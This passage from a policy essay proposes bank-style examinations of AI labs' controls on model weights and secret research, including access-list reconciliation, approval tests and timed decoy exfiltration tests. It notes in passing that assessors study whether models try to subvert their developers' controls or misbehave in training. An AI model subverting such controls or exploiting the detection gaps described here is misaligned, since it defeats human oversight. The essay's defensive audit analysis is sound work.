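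OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access on 12 September. In November the company named four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research will put six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert their developers' controls (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)).
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).
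- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

This is narrower than Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) both called the pilot much more restrictive than employee-level access, though Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors. OpenAI gives each assessor the access that OpenAI considers necessary for an agreed task. A lab has a legitimate reason to limit access, since every evaluator with full access is another insider. But if the lab also decides what is relevant, it can steer an evaluator away from its worst problem.

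One of OpenAI's conditions would seriously hamper an inspection of barriers. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Bank examiners rely on interviews because the worst habits often leave no records. If an engineer told Apollo that managers regularly skip the approval step for weights, but no record existed and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions.

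Google and Meta also joined Anthropic and OpenAI in a pilot with METR, an outside evaluator, in February and March 2026. They gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning (METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026)). This access helps METR judge the models, but METR learns little from it about who can copy them.

OpenAI's four announced assessments are meant to find out whether its models are dangerous. None focuses mainly on who can access the weights or restricted research, and although the evaluators might notice a weak barrier, nobody has asked them to look for one.

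| Check | What the checker does | Could it find a person with improper access? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE frameworks | Reads the company's description | No |
| SOC 2 Type I | Assesses the design of controls on one date | Unlikely |
| SOC 2 Type II | Also tests samples of records | Sometimes, if the audit covers that system |
| Penetration test | Attacks the barrier | Yes, if the lab includes it in the test |
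| Review of a risk report | Reads evidence and questions staff | Unlikely |
| Embedded evaluation | Investigates from inside | Yes, if the task includes it |

### What a bank-style examination would ask of a lab

An examiner could mostly use methods adapted from the SEC and FINRA. The table shows what a lab could probably provide if its procedures were like those Anthropic has published. Other labs have published less about how they control access, so they may have less to show.

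| Request | What the lab could probably produce today | What public evidence can't show |
|---|---|---|
| People with access to each asset | A list for weights, and partial lists for secret research | How many people are on them |
| Approval records | Who asked, why, who agreed and when access expired | How many requests colleagues reject |
| Access logs matched to job roles | Logs, but the matching may take work | Whether people open files they don't need |
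| Exceptions for executives | Known exceptions to the rules | Whether senior people are among them |
| Partner access | Contracts and lists of organisations | Which individuals can get in |
| Decoy test | Alerts from existing decoys, perhaps | How long a theft would go unnoticed |

The examiner should ask for two versions of the access list. Managers write the first, naming everyone who is supposed to have access to the weights. The second comes from the permission system and includes anyone who could grant themselves access, such as an administrator. If the managers name 60 people and the system lists 94, the examiner should ask about the other 34 accounts. Some will belong to automated programs and some to people who changed teams. The second list would also show whether Anthropic's "sophisticated insiders" number closer to 50 or 500. When the lab is protecting a research method, the list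 should also include former employees.

Next, the examiner compares the approvals with the storage system's record of who opened the weights. If people opened them 412 times in a quarter but only 398 of those have a matching approval, someone has to explain the other 14.

The comparison doesn't show whether approvers think before they agree. To test this, the examiner could have an engineer submit 20 requests with poor justifications, such as wanting the weights for a task that an ordinary query would handle. If colleagues approve 15 of them, the second signature adds little protection.

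Matching logs to job roles will catch someone who moved to marketing in March and still opened research files in May. It would not have caught Linwei Ding, because his job at Google entitled him to read the files he took. The examiner therefore also has to check how much each person reads and where copies go. If an engineer who normally opens ten design documents a week suddenly opens 300, someone should call to ask why, even if the engineer had permission to open them all.

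Executives need the same scrutiny. In 2012, the SEC's staff found that some brokers did not monitor senior managers. The examiner should ask whether the chief executive can get the weights without a second person's approval, and whether the head of security can alter the logs alone. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it was still reducing exceptions to its controls. A list of those exceptions would be one of the most useful documents an examiner could request, and one that a lab is very unlikely to publish.

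To check partners' access, the examiner should use a contractor's login to try to use a model outside that contractor's assigned work. This test takes a few minutes, and running it at Anthropic on the day Project Glasswing launched might have exposed the flaw that let contractors reach Mythos Preview. Cloud companies are harder to check because a lab can't log in to their internal systems, but it can ask each provider how many of its staff can physically access the machines and what stops them from reading the weights.

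Barriers around secret research need a different test. An employee outside the compartment could ask the company's internal AI assistant about a secret project, or search the calendar for its code name. The barrier has failed if the assistant gives the employee information about the project.

The decoy test comes last. The lab creates a file with the size, format and name of a real set of weights, but fills it with random numbers. Only the examiner and one or two senior people know about the decoy. An engineer with ordinary approved access then tries to send the file to a computer outside the company, and the examiner times how long the security team takes to stop the transfer. At 10 megabytes per second, a team that took six hours would let out 216 gigabytes, more than a fifth of a one-terabyte model.

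One success doesn't prove much. If a security team catches each attempt with probability d, independently of the others, it passes k tests in a row with probability

d^k

A team that misses one theft in five would still pass all three of three tests about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 51%). Bringing its chance of a perfect score below 5% would take 14 tests. The tests should also vary in method and speed, because 14 identical transfers mostly measure whether the team can recognise that one transfer.

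Even a thorough examination would miss a researcher who explains a secret method to a friend over dinner.

### Leaks through examiners, missing expertise and box-ticking

Labs can reasonably worry that examiners will leak information. A foreign intelligence agency could use a list of everyone who can access the weights to find people to bribe. An examiner who visits several labs could also reveal one company's methods to another, by accident or in a later job.

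Examiners don't need the weights, and they rarely need to understand a secret method to check who has read about it. They can work on the lab's computers, seeing numbers instead of names until they find something suspicious. If six examiners did learn a secret that 50 employees already knew, and each person had a 0.1% chance of leaking it each year, the yearly risk of a leak would rise from 4.9% to 5.4%. If the secret is a file, an examination that removed access for 20 people who no longer needed it would lower the risk by more than the examiners had raised it.

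METR has already had to solve this problem, because several competing labs trust it with unreleased models. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Staff refer to each model by an animal name, such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Only the researchers working on an evaluation can see the model's answers. New employees practise deflecting awkward questions, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses. Its list of easy mistakes includes betting on prediction markets where staff may have inside knowledge, and saying that METR does *not* have access to something, because declining to comment the next time would then reveal that it does. METR also has a SOC 2 certificate, but only Type I.

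Government offices that receive reports from AI labs need barriers too. SB 53 requires California's emergency office to limit access to reports on internal models to staff with a specific need to see them. If several states collect such reports, more copies will exist in more places. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states exchange the reports through a platform that financial regulators already use, which would at least be safer than email.

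Lack of expertise is a more serious problem today. A state office that hired its first full-time employee in September can't inspect OpenAI in January, and a security engineer who could do the work can earn far more at a lab. But there are few labs to inspect. If eight people spent six weeks a year at each of the 12 companies in METR's comparison, the work would take about 13 full-time examiners, compared with the 942 the SEC budgeted for in 2026. Much of the job is ordinary auditing, such as comparing two lists and asking about the differences, and a regulator could hire outside specialists for the penetration tests. It could also let METR or a similar organisation do the first examinations, provided the regulator chose and paid that organisation.

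Labs can comply with detailed rules without improving security. For example, a rule that two people must approve every request for weights does little if one of them approves every request without checking it. Technology also changes faster than legislation. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that SB 53 is hard to update and that a federal law should let agencies develop standards and hold companies to them.

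Vague rules such as SB 53's have the opposite fault, because a company can satisfy them with almost any policy it writes. A regulator could avoid much of this by letting each lab design its own controls but requiring results. For example, the lab would have to stop a decoy transfer before a set share of the file gets out, and explain every access that has no approval. A lab could still prepare for the test, but doing so would improve its ability to catch thieves.
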